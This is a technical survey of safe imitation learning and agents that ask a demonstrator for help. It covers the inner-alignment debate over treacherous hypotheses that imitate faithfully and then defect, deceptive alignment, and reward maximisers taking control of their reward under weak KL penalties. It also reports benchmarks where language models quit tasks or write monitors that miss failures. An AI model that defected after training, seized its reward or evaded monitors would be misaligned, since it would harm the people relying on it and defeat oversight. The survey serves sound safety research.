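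The assumption is easier to satisfy for an imitator than for an agent that models the world. The world contains the agent's own computer, so a complete model of the world would have to include the machine running that model. An imitator only has to model one demonstrator, and *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* points out that the imitator can be bigger than the demonstrator.

Designers also have to choose β or α without knowing the prior probability of the truth. If they overestimate it, they may set the safety margin too small, and if they underestimate it, the agent queries more than it needs to. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true policy, but give no general advice on estimating that prior.

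Neither design is practical in its general form. The pessimistic agent must compare plans across all the models in its top set, and Cohen and Hutter call it tractable only for very simple lists of models. The imitator is computable if its list contains only programs that run in linear time, but there are still far too many such programs to run. The travel agency example was manageable because the imitator could keep separate probabilities for the 12 features.

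### Did this solve inner alignment?

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (Cohen, 2021) presented an early version of the imitator to other alignment researchers in February 2021. Inner alignment is the problem that a training process may select a program with goals of its own. One of the imitator's hypotheses about the demonstrator might be such a program. It could predict the demonstrator perfectly for years to gain probability, then predict a harmful action when that served its goals. An imitator that followed its most probable hypothesis would carry out the action, but the conservative imitator would query the demonstrator instead, because the true policy gives the action a probability of 0.

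Paul Christiano objected that this could take too many queries. Suppose there are *N* hypotheses, one of them true, and *N* decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the false hypotheses agree on the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, only one false hypothesis disagrees with the correct action. In every case, one hypothesis differs from all the rest and the agent can't tell whether it is the true one, so it has to query on all *N* decisions. Cohen accepted the conclusion and added that the bound he had proved was even worse.

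Cohen nevertheless thought the case unrealistic, because an ordinary observation should refute at least half of the false hypotheses that are more probable than the truth. About 20 observations would then rule out a million of them. The hypotheses left would be those that deliberately predict correctly until they turn treacherous, and the number of queries would depend on how probable these are compared with the truth. Cohen expected a treacherous program to be longer, and so less probable, because it has to compute the correct prediction and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than its own subroutines, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. If a model of a person takes a trillion bits, he would not be surprised if the honest model needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. The treacherous model would then be about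 10³⁰ times more probable, and if the number of queries grew in proportion, it would be hopelessly large.

Kosoy proposed a way to reduce queries when the demonstrator is deterministic and has two possible actions. The method assumes that the treacherous hypotheses have a total prior of at most ε and that the true hypothesis has a prior of at least δ. For each action, the agent adds up the prior probabilities of the unrefuted hypotheses that predict it. If one action leads by more than ε, the agent takes it without querying, because the treacherous hypotheses cannot have decided the outcome. Otherwise it queries, unless all the unrefuted hypotheses predict the same action. At first each query roughly halves the remaining probability, and later each one refutes at least one hypothesis, so the number of queries is on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, that is roughly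 110 queries, compared with up to 100,000 if the agent queried whenever any hypothesis disagreed.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for deterministic demonstrators, but thought that ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also asked whether it is always safe to wait for an answer, because many systems might stop to query at the same moment.

Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", at first objected that Cohen had assumed the problem away by making the trained model a perfect Bayesian. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the Bayesian calculation corresponds to the training process. The hypotheses it selects can still be programs with their own goals, and the algorithm limits what they can do. Hubinger withdrew the objection and became more enthusiastic about the work. He still thought most of the danger came from the difference between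 Bayesian updating and the methods that train neural networks, which search step by step for one good model instead of keeping a ranked list of hypotheses that includes the true one.

Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and checking whether they agree. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence. Kosoy also suggested training a predictor only in artificial environments, where its errors do no harm and it cannot tell training from real use. Hubinger doubted that this could work for a competitive system, since any system that reads text from the internet could work out whether it was in training. Kosoy replied that this doubt was about realizability, because the predictor could not distinguish the real environment from the artificial ones if they all came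 from the same prior. Hubinger agreed that this was the difficulty, but seriously questioned whether realizability would hold in practice.

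## Generalising between similar states

A driver never meets exactly the same traffic twice, but an action that was safe yesterday is usually safe in similar traffic today. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build an agent on this idea, replacing "the same state" in the copying rule with "a similar state". Unlike Kosoy's agent, it needs no hypotheses about how the world works. It measures how far the current state is from the states in which it has seen the demonstrator act, and queries if the distance is too large.

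### Local generalization

A state here is a list of *n* numbers, such as a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The distance between two states is the ordinary straight-line distance. Write *m*(*s*) for the action the demonstrator takes in state *s*, and μ(*s*, *a*) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe on the current step after taking action *a* in *s*. A catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. Local generalization holds if there is a number *L* such that, for all states *s* and *s*′,

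|μ(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − μ(*s*, *m*(*s*′))| ≤ *L* × distance between *s* and *s*′

The two terms on the left compare two actions in the current state *s*, the one the demonstrator would take there and the one the demonstrator took in *s*′. Suppose the state is the distance to an obstacle and *L* is 0.0001 per metre. If the driver braked at 30 m, braking at 32 m is at most 0.0002 less safe than whatever the driver would do at 32 m.

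The demonstrator doesn't have to take the same action in similar states. Beyond some distance, the driver drives on instead of braking, and near that distance both actions are almost equally safe. Local generalization rules out only pairs of nearby states where applying what was learned in one would be much more dangerous in the other.

If the demonstrator always takes the safest action, local generalization follows from a simpler condition, that the safety of each fixed action changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between states. In *s*′, the action *m*(*s*′) is at least as safe as *m*(*s*). Moving from *s*′ to *s* changes the safety of each action by at most *L* times the distance, so *m*(*s*′) can be less safe than *m*(*s*) in *s* by at most 2*L* times the distance.

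Plaut and colleagues illustrate the assumption with two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm across and the other 3.1 mm, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a state encoding that recorded only the size would violate local generalization. They argue that the two situations would then not really be similar, so a better encoding of the X-rays would put them far apart.

This reply moves the difficulty into the encoding. Two photographs might show the same street with a parked car, except that in one a child is crouching behind the car, with only a shoe visible under the bumper. The driver would drive on in the empty street and brake for the child. Measured pixel by pixel, the photographs might be 0.001 apart, on a scale where two unrelated photographs are 1 apart. If driving on raises the chance of a fatal accident by 0.2 when the child is there, *L* has to be at least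 200, and a safety guarantee proportional to *L* is nearly worthless. An encoding with a separate number for people near the road would put the two scenes far apart, but somebody has to know that this number matters, and a program has to detect the child from the visible shoe.

If the child is completely hidden, the photographs are identical and no encoding can distinguish them. A driver who had seen the child run behind the car would still brake, so the state description is incomplete, as it was for the car without a microphone. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state.

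The agent needs only a procedure that returns the distance to the nearest relevant state in its record. It doesn't need to know *L* or the encoding. This makes the algorithm simpler, but designers who don't know *L* cannot calculate how much risk the agent is taking.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

In the 2024 paper, safety over a run of *T* steps is the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe on each step. An agent with a 0.9999 chance per step survives 10,000 steps with probability 0.37. Regret is the demonstrator's product minus the agent's, both evaluated on the states the agent meets. The aim is for both regret and the share of steps with a query to tend to 0 as *T* grows.

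Most work on online learning, in which an agent must perform well while it learns, requires only that the average loss per step tend to 0. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps does well by that standard. If each mistake is fatal with probability 0.01, the agent's chance of surviving all of them is about 0.00004.

The agent never observes μ, because people can see whether a crash happened but not how probable it was. The agent learns about danger only from the demonstrator's answers.

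Local generalization alone does not make the aim achievable. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than *T*, the agent's regret tends to 1 in the worst case, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the demonstrator is perfectly safe.

In their construction, each state is a random point between 0 and 1, and this interval is divided into *f* equal sections. Within each section, one of two actions carries no risk, while the other's risk rises from 0 at the edges to *L*/(2*f*) in the middle. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the safe action can differ from one section to the next without violating local generalization, and the agent learns nothing about other sections from a query in one.

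With *L* = 1, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, the queries reach at most a tenth of the sections. In the others the agent has to guess, and about half of its guesses are wrong, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's probability of surviving is about 1 in 77,000. Knowing *L* and all the states in advance would not help it.

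### How simple the demonstrator has to be

The demonstrator in that construction could be following any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ patterns. A guarantee becomes possible if the agent knows that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class. Two standard measures of simplicity apply when there are two actions.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of policies that choose between two actions is the size of the largest set of states for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. Suppose a driver brakes for any obstacle closer than some fixed distance, which the car does not know. The class then contains one policy for each possible distance. For a single obstacle, some of these policies brake and others don't. For two obstacles at different distances, no policy brakes for the farther one but not the nearer one, so the VC dimension is 1. If the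 driver's action in each of 10,000 sections of road were instead independent of the others, the VC dimension would be 10,000.

The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner. The opponent picks each state after seeing the learner's earlier guesses, but some policy in the class must fit all the answers. If there are 128 possible braking distances, the dimension is 7, because the opponent can halve the possibilities seven times. Each time, it presents an obstacle that splits the remaining distances in half, declares the learner's guess wrong and keeps the half that fits that answer. If the braking distance can be any real number, the opponent can continue forever, so the dimension is infinite.

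Such an opponent has to aim ever more precisely at the point where the driver's action changes, which smoothness prevents. States are σ-smooth if no set of them is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed reference distribution. If that distribution is uniform, σ = 0.1 and obstacles are up to 100 m away, the next obstacle has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling within any particular centimetre. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee covers smooth states if the VC dimension is finite, and arbitrary states if the Littlestone dimension is finite.

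### Propose an action, then look for a precedent

The algorithm approximates the policy class with a finite list of policies and keeps a weight for each one. It uses the weights to choose a policy, which proposes an action. At random moments it also queries the demonstrator and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer. This part of the algorithm is a version of Hedge, a standard method in online learning.

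Before acting, the agent searches its record for the nearest state in which the demonstrator took the proposed action. If that state is farther away than a set threshold, the agent queries. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

Suppose the threshold is 5 m, and the driver has demonstrated braking at 20 m and driving on at 60 m. At 22 m the car may brake without asking, because the precedent at 20 m differs by only 2 m. If the chosen policy proposes driving on, the nearest precedent is the one at 60 m, which differs by 38 m, so the car queries. With a threshold of 0, this check would allow only actions the demonstrator had taken in exactly the same state, as the copying rule does.

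Hedge limits the number of steps on which the agent departs from what the demonstrator would do, and the check limits the extra risk of each departure to *L* times the threshold. With 200 departures, *L* = 0.0001 per metre and a threshold of 5 m, the extra chance of catastrophe over the whole run is at most 10 per cent. A threshold of 0.5 m reduces this limit to 1 per cent, but the car then needs about ten times as many precedents to cover the same range of distances.

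Plaut and colleagues let the threshold shrink as the planned number of steps, *T*, grows. If each state is described by *n* numbers, the extra chance of catastrophe then falls roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), and the share of steps with a query falls roughly as *T*^(−1/(4*n*+2)). For *n* = 1 and a million steps, these are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound on risk covers the entire run from its first step. It applies to a series of agents, each tuned to its own *T*, just as Kosoy's bound applies to a series of agents, each tuned to its own planning horizon.

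For states described by one number, they also give an algorithm whose bounds contain no hidden constants. It divides the line into intervals of length 1/*g*, queries once in each interval it enters and repeats the answer there. After *T*/*g* steps in one interval, it splits the interval in half and looks for a precedent in the relevant half, querying if there is none. If the demonstrator's policy divides the line into *K* stretches with one action each, and the states span a length *D*, then

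extra chance of catastrophe ≤ 2*LKT*/*g*²

number of queries ≤ (*D* + 4) × *g*

For a million steps, *L* = *D* = 1, *K* = 2 and *g* = 31,623, the extra risk is at most 0.4 per cent, and the agent queries on at most 16 per cent of steps. The bounds hold even if an opponent picks the states, and even though the class of braking distances has infinite Littlestone dimension. With 10,000 stretches, the bound on the risk would be 20, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

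All of this depends on a wrong action being only slightly worse than the right one when a precedent is close. If any departure from the demonstrator were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that no agent can do this in general with few queries, even for smooth states and a finite VC dimension. The two photographs of the street come close to the case where any departure is fatal.

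The theorem limits only the extra risk, so the demonstrator has to be safe too. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if there isn't one.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics extends the method to an agent that has to perform a task. The agent acts in a Markov decision process with traps, no restarts and possibly infinitely many states. The "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one wrong action ruins everything, shows that no agent can succeed there without help. Plaut and colleagues obtain a guarantee for an agent with a demonstrator, using three reductions to turn an ordinary prediction algorithm into a safe agent.

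| Reduction | Change to the algorithm | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| From answers on every step to answers only after queries | Query at random on about *k* of the *T* steps and learn only from those | Expected mistakes: *T*/*k* times the bound for *k* steps with answers |
| From predicting the demonstrator to avoiding catastrophe | Also query when the proposed action has no precedent nearby | Extra risk, added up over the run: *L* × threshold × mistakes |
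| From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward | None | Lost reward: (*T* + 1) × extra risk |

For example, if the prediction algorithm makes at most 20 mistakes in 100,000 steps with answers, an agent that queries on a random tenth of its steps makes an average of at most 200 mistakes in a million steps. This method also assumes realizability, but only for the demonstrator, whose policy must belong to the known class.

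The proof that an agent that avoids catastrophe also earns reward uses the fact that the agent never observes μ. The agent's behaviour therefore cannot depend on μ, and its guarantee holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization. If μ is the probability of moving into a chosen set of states, the guarantee implies that the agent is almost as likely as the demonstrator to be in that set. This step requires the consequences of the demonstrator's actions, not only their immediate danger, to generalise between similar states.

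The lost reward has two parts. The first is the difference between what the demonstrator earns in its own states and what it would earn in the agent's. The second is the difference between what the demonstrator would earn in the agent's states and what the agent earns there. With an extra risk of 0.01 over 1,000 steps, the two parts total at most about ten steps' reward.

Here the agent and the demonstrator start in the same state and then diverge. If the demonstrator reaches heaven and the agent hell, the agent's regret is *T* − 1, so the result can't count as a success. The agent doesn't learn from its rewards, so it has no way to discover that another action earns more reward than the demonstrator's. Kosoy's bound covers only finitely many states, but her agent can outperform a mediocre demonstrator.

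### The cost of many dimensions

The final theorem bounds both the total regret and the number of queries by a quantity that grows as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound per step therefore shrinks as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). This tends to 0 for every *n*, but very slowly when a state contains many numbers.

| Numbers describing a state (*n*) | Per-step quantity after a million steps | Steps until it reaches 0.01 |
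|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 0.93 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The cause is the number of precedents the agent needs. Ten precedents spaced 0.1 apart cover a line of length 1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 at the same spacing takes ten billion. The missing mass falls slowly when states have many features for the same reason.

Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting the agent with recorded demonstrations, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with queries. A good encoding could also reduce a camera image to a few important numbers, but if the encoding left out the child's shoe, the car would be more dangerous even though the bound was smaller.

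### Expanding a known safe set

Older work on safe exploration uses similarity between states without a demonstrator. The agent starts in a set of states that its designers know to be safe, measures how close each state is to danger, and assumes that the danger changes only gradually between similar states. It then adds to the set every state that must be safe under this assumption, and explores from the larger set. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause developed such a method for finite Markov decision processes in 2016.

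Suppose a rover tips over on slopes steeper than 30 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. If it measures 20 degrees at its landing site, every point within 5 m is safe. If it then drives 4 m and measures 24 degrees, every point within 3 m of its new position is also safe. It must also check that it can get back, because a crater with a gentle floor may have walls that the rover can slide down but not climb.

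For this approach, designers must supply a safe starting point and either a limit on how fast danger can change or a statistical model of how it changes. The danger must also be measurable before it becomes fatal. A slope can be measured in time, but the chance that a child will run into the road usually can't. Plaut's agent needs none of this because it can ask the demonstrator. The demonstrator can also lead it past a ridge to safe ground on the other side, whereas a rover that expands its safe set step by step would have to stop at the ridge. Both methods fail where danger rises more sharply than they assume, such as at a cliff edge.

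Other methods start from a complete policy known to be safe by some margin. Plaut and colleagues point out that two recent methods of this kind also require periodic restarts and let the agent observe the safety costs.

### Asking for help in experiments

The theorems assume a perfect measure of distance, which in practice would amount to a perfect detector of unfamiliar states. Experiments use imperfect signals instead, and the easiest to obtain is the agent's own uncertainty about what to do. *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries* (2024) reports that in *Lunar Lander*, a simulated landing task, a system using such signals made about 18 queries and failed about as rarely as one that always asked, which made 200.

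Uncertainty worked less well when the situation had changed in a way the agent did not detect. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent had learned to run right, not to collect coins, so it jumped over the coin and carried on. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, acted as the demonstrator.

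The researchers tested five measures of uncertainty on 1,000 game levels. Asking for help always improved the results, but the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle. An agent that asked just as often but at random moments did significantly better, probably because it got help before it made its mistake.

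The researchers also tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns to map familiar observations close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of novelty. It did better than the uncertainty measures but only about as well as asking for help at random. To see how much better a strategy could do, they trained two controllers directly on the changed game. The controller that saw the screen asked for help on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The controller that saw only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4 per cent when it wasn't, mainly near ledges, so the features apparently did not represent the coin at all.

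In terms of local generalization, the agent's encoding placed a screen with a misplaced coin close to ordinary screens. The agent had not needed to track the coin's position in training, because running right was enough to reach it. A detector that uses the same features will also miss the difference, however accurately it measures distance.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 23 methods in 19 environments that included mazes, video games and robot manipulation. The agents trained without access to an expert and then had to decide when to hand control to one in changed tasks. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again outperformed more sophisticated methods in several. Simple confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19. Controllers trained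 with access to the test tasks showed that much better strategies often existed. These controllers usually did best when they could see the raw observations.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that many detectors mistakenly treat uncertainty, or a large distance between learned features, as unfamiliarity. A car's uncertainty may be high at a familiar fork because both roads are equally good, and it may be low in a street the car has never seen if driving on seems clearly right. The paper finds that larger models and more data do not remove the resulting errors. According to *SAFECAST* (2026), robot failure detectors calibrated only on familiar runs can warn late or not at all when the lighting, the objects or the wording of an instruction changes.

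### Language models that should stop or ask

Agents built on language models can be told in plain words to be careful. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with incomplete instructions, such as transferring money or unlocking a door. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them that they must quit if they lacked information or could not rule out harm raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 per cent of the tasks and more than doubled its safety score, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit. Another language model assigned the scores. Quitting helps only where stopping is safe, and a car in the middle of overtaking cannot safely stop.

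Knowing when to ask is harder if the model discovers only during the work that information is missing or contradictory. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or contradicted information in 300 programming and database tasks and gave the models a tool for asking a simulated person. Four models from early 2026 solved 86 to 91 per cent of the database tasks when they had all the information, but only 5 to 39 per cent when they had to find the gaps and ask. On the programming tasks, the rate fell from 67–85 per cent to 1–9 per cent. Training a smaller model with rewards for well-aimed questions improved its questions and its results, and the gains carried over between the two kinds of task.

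*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how models respond to small differences that matter, like the child's shoe. It uses 48 pairs of nearly identical situations, such as moving a file to the trash and deleting it permanently. The ten models' willingness to act changed in the intended direction in only 46 to 71 per cent of the pairs. All ten also stopped to ask less often when they carried out the task themselves than when they judged a proposed action. One model's rate of asking fell from 47.5 to 4.2 per cent. Some pairs differed in more than one respect, so the results for individual features are less certain. When a written policy settled the answer, the three models tested on this followed it almost perfectly.

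Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied programs that language models write but that run without the models. The models had to include checks in some of these programs to raise an alarm if the environment stopped behaving as expected. The researchers changed the environment and looked at the cases in which a program lost more than half its performance. The checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed 52 per cent of these failures in the game Seaquest and 89 per cent in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps from which the program compiles a daily report. They caught all eight failures in the survival game Craftax.

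A general monitor that flagged any departure from normal records missed only 5 per cent of the Seaquest failures, but it also raised the alarm in 69 per cent of the cases in which the program still worked after the change. An agent that queried the demonstrator at every alarm would waste much of the demonstrator's time, because many unfamiliar states are harmless.

Codex's checks caught far more failures when it knew what they were for. After Cao and colleagues told it that only an alarm would call it back, the checks in its new programs missed 6 per cent of failures in Seaquest, down from 69 per cent, and none in AppWorld, down from 95 per cent. Three open models still missed 84 to 100 per cent after the same explanation. The researchers counted an alarm at any point in an episode as a detection, even if the damage had already begun. A late alarm is soon enough for a faulty report, which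 Codex could usually repair once called, but it may be too late for an agent that has entered a trap.

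## Whether a learned imitator of people stays safe in new situations

An imitator that can't ask for help has to guess what a person would do in any situation that its recordings don't cover. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a sufficiently advanced imitator would still be very unlikely to cause human extinction. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

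1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
3. An imitator that gained total control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.
4. An advanced imitator will imitate humans well.
5. An advanced imitator would therefore very probably not cause human extinction.

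The conclusion applies only to programs that learn purely by imitation, and it covers only extinction, not lesser harms such as the car crashes a program will cause if it imitates careless drivers.

An imitator can match people closely in every recorded situation and still act differently from them in others, and no recording shows a person who is able to take control of the world. *World Action Planner* (2026) constructs a worst case in which the expert's action in each state is an independent random choice, so recordings of other states don't help predict the action in an unvisited one. Real people are more consistent than that, but premise 4 requires their recorded behaviour to be good evidence even about situations very unlike the recorded ones.

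### Six arguments against imitators

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would be dangerous. Three of them describe how something dangerous might arise inside a predictor. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's Attention Director Argument, the part of the program that chooses what to compute seizes resources to improve its predictions. In his Rational Subroutine Argument, a program that can simulate human planning contains a planner, which begins to pursue its own goals. In Paul Christiano's Cartesian Demon Argument, the predictor gives weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data and will insert harmful errors at a well-chosen moment.

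The other three arguments depend more directly on how imitation carries over to new situations. Cohen and Hutter take the Character Destiny Argument from a story by Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator of human writing starts treating its own output as the origin story of a superintelligence and continues the story until the superintelligence takes over. They reply that this is unlikely unless somebody sets it up deliberately, and that even then the imitator would write what a human author would write. Human authors can describe a takeover of a fictional world, but they don't know a plan that would work in the real one.

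*Imitation learning considered unsafe* (Krueger, 2019) presents the Simplicity of Optimality Argument. A flexible program that prefers simple explanations should learn the process behind people's decisions, including planning, but only approximately. If people plan over a limited period and the program learns to plan without that limit, it may make far-reaching plans that no person would make.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its data. A shopkeeper who plans a month ahead might order the same stock as one who plans a century ahead, but the second would also be buying up land. Records of human behaviour contain many long-term opportunities that people ignored, and each one is evidence against unlimited planning. A rule under which people act with their usual limitations in most contexts and optimally in a few special ones would be more complicated than the truth, so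 a preference for simplicity counts against it.

This is convincing for a predictor that weighs all the hypotheses at once. A neural network might instead learn first that people plan and only later how limited their plans are, and it could be dangerous if its designers deployed it in between. A commenter on Krueger's post suggested testing the imitator with a second program that tries to tell it from the person. The second program might flag taking over an AI laboratory by force as something the person would not do, even though no recording covers the case. But it would have to generalise well too, and Krueger did not expect practical systems to generalise that well in time.

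In the deceptive alignment argument, a subagent inside a neural network imitates people perfectly during training, so training has no errors to correct, and the subagent pursues its own goal afterwards. The argument goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) and is the neural-network version of the treacherous hypotheses that Cohen and Christiano discussed.

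Cohen and Hutter make two objections:

- The subagent would need to believe that it lives in a world that continues after the next adjustment of the network. Nothing in the task of predicting one human action requires that belief.
- The subagent could not protect itself. During training, its only useful job is to approve the output of the part that imitates people, and a fixed "yes" would do that job as well. Further training should therefore replace the subagent or wear it away.

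They concede that the second objection is not conclusive, because it depends on how designers build the network. If the same parameters serve both the imitation and the subagent, the pressure to remove the subagent is less direct. They also point out that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deception might happen, and gave examples of reinforcement learners, not imitators.

### What a person would do with far more power

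An imitator that generalises perfectly, doing exactly what the person would do, is only as safe as that person, and critics think premise 1 is little evidence of how safe that is. They argue that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to. History is therefore consistent both with the view that people would refuse total control and with the view that some would seize it. This is the same problem as in the greenhouse with the locked door, because more recordings of people with ordinary power would not show what they would do with vastly more power.

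Defenders of the argument reply that most people don't seek extreme power, and that somebody with $10 million would sooner invest it safely than gamble it for a chance at $10 trillion. A good imitator would share that attitude. They also argue that people gain power gradually, so an imitator would treat a sudden leap as out of character. Many imitators would probably exist at once, which would make it hard for any one to overpower the rest.

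One critic replied that people gain power gradually only because they can't gain it faster. He would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted to get $10 trillion without other people's consent, given a real chance. Both his view and the defenders' are guesses, because nobody has data on such a choice.

The objection weakens premise 1 more than it weakens the conclusion. Both sides expect that the great majority of people would not want human extinction, even if they had total control, so the conclusion depends mostly on premise 2. But if even one person in 10,000 would accept extinction, and a million imitators each copied a different person, about 100 imitators would copy such a person. Designers can choose whom to imitate, but they cannot check their choice without giving somebody total control.

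The critic agreed that imitators are probably safe, but for a different reason: they are unlikely to become powerful enough to take over. That reason no longer holds if designers find a way to make them more powerful.

### Imitators that also learn from reward

Designers have a motive to go beyond imitation, because they want machines that can outperform people. A person who meets something new may spend months learning about it, and sceptics doubt that a program trained only on recordings can reproduce that process. Further training with rewards might give the program this ability, but Cohen and Hutter's argument does not cover a program trained that way. Suppose a program learns Pac-Man from players who always spare the ghosts. If its designers then train it to raise its score, it will soon start to eat the ghosts, because eating them earns points.

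A perfect imitator generalises correctly to a new situation by doing whatever the person would do there, whereas a reward maximiser does so by doing whatever earns the most reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares a reward maximiser to a bear that learned tricks for fish as a cub and, once grown, realises that it can take the fish. An agent that never interfered with its reward during training could likewise infer, correctly, that interfering would earn it more reward. Cohen and Hutter regard competent agents that plan over the long term as a serious extinction risk and want regulators to treat these agents separately from imitators.

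Developers of language models have combined the two methods by training a base model to predict human text, then training it further with rewards and penalising it for departing from the base model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, described all the leading language models of the time this way. Those models were no longer pure imitators, and how closely they still resembled the people whose text they learned from depended on how effective the penalty was.

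The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the agent's policy π from the base policy β. Added up over all possible courses of action *a*, it is

KL(π‖β) = sum of π(*a*) × ln(π(*a*)/β(*a*))

An agent that always takes an action that the base policy gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the base policy never takes an action, any agent that might take it has an infinite divergence. If the base policy is the demonstrator's own, any finite limit on the divergence would therefore forbid everything the demonstrator never does, just as the copying rule does. A limit of 0.01 on total variation distance would still let an agent give a probability of 1 per cent to a plan that the demonstrator would never follow.

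However, designers have only a learned imitation of the demonstrator's policy. Suppose the demonstrator would never open a certain valve, but the imitator gives opening it a probability of 0.01 because its training data don't rule it out. The demonstrator's divergence from the imitator, which training tries to minimise, is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is good. An agent that always opens the valve has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator, so a moderate limit would allow it, even though its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

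### Why the penalty weakens in new situations

An imitator gives the valve some probability because it does not know enough to rule the action out, and it knows least in new situations. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and gives a program of *n* bits a prior of 2⁻ⁿ. The proof takes an event that has never happened before, such as the first snowfall in the agent's history, and works as follows:

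1. For every candidate model of the demonstrator, the list also contains a modified version. It behaves identically until the event, then follows a plan that earns almost the maximum reward.
2. The modification makes the program at most Δ bits longer, so the modified version has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior of the original.
3. Until the event happens, both versions make the same predictions, so no demonstration can change this ratio.
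4. When it happens, the modified versions therefore hold at least about 2^(−Δ) of the total probability. The imitator gives the reward-maximising plan at least that much probability too.

The divergence of an agent that switches to this plan is then at most Δ bits, or Δ × ln 2 nats. (The published theorem states a bound about twice as large, but its proof gives this one.) If Δ is 30, for example, the imitator assigns the plan a probability of at least about one in a billion, and the agent can follow it for the rest of its life with a total divergence of at most 21 nats. Over a million steps, that averages at most about 0.00002 nats per step.

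Cohen and Hutter's proof about precedent used a similar argument. Their agent was cautious because it could not rule out that rewards would stop after a new event. But in this case, the imitator cannot rule out that the demonstrator would behave quite differently after a new event, and an agent seeking reward can exploit that doubt.

Δ is a small constant plus the lengths of three programs. The first computes the event, the second computes the reward, and the third computes the reward the plan aims for multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The third program's length can grow with the history, but only about as fast as the number of digits in the history's length.

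The bound does not depend on how safe the demonstrator is, and more demonstrations hardly help. As they accumulate, more of the simplest events have already happened, so the next unprecedented event takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching step 10¹⁰⁰ is a very distant event with a very short description. If the agent has no need to act soon, it can behave exactly like the imitator, which uses none of its allowance, until a simple new event occurs, and then use the whole allowance.

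The theorem shows that a policy with a high reward and a low divergence exists. Such a policy is dangerous only if earning almost the maximum reward is harmful, for example because the surest way to earn it is to take control of the reward. Cohen and colleagues find that plausible for very capable agents. The imitator in the theorem is also impossible to build. A real imitator would include fewer policies, which might exclude such switches but might then exclude the true policy too.

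### A teacher who stops talking

To test whether the effect occurs in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or word fragments).

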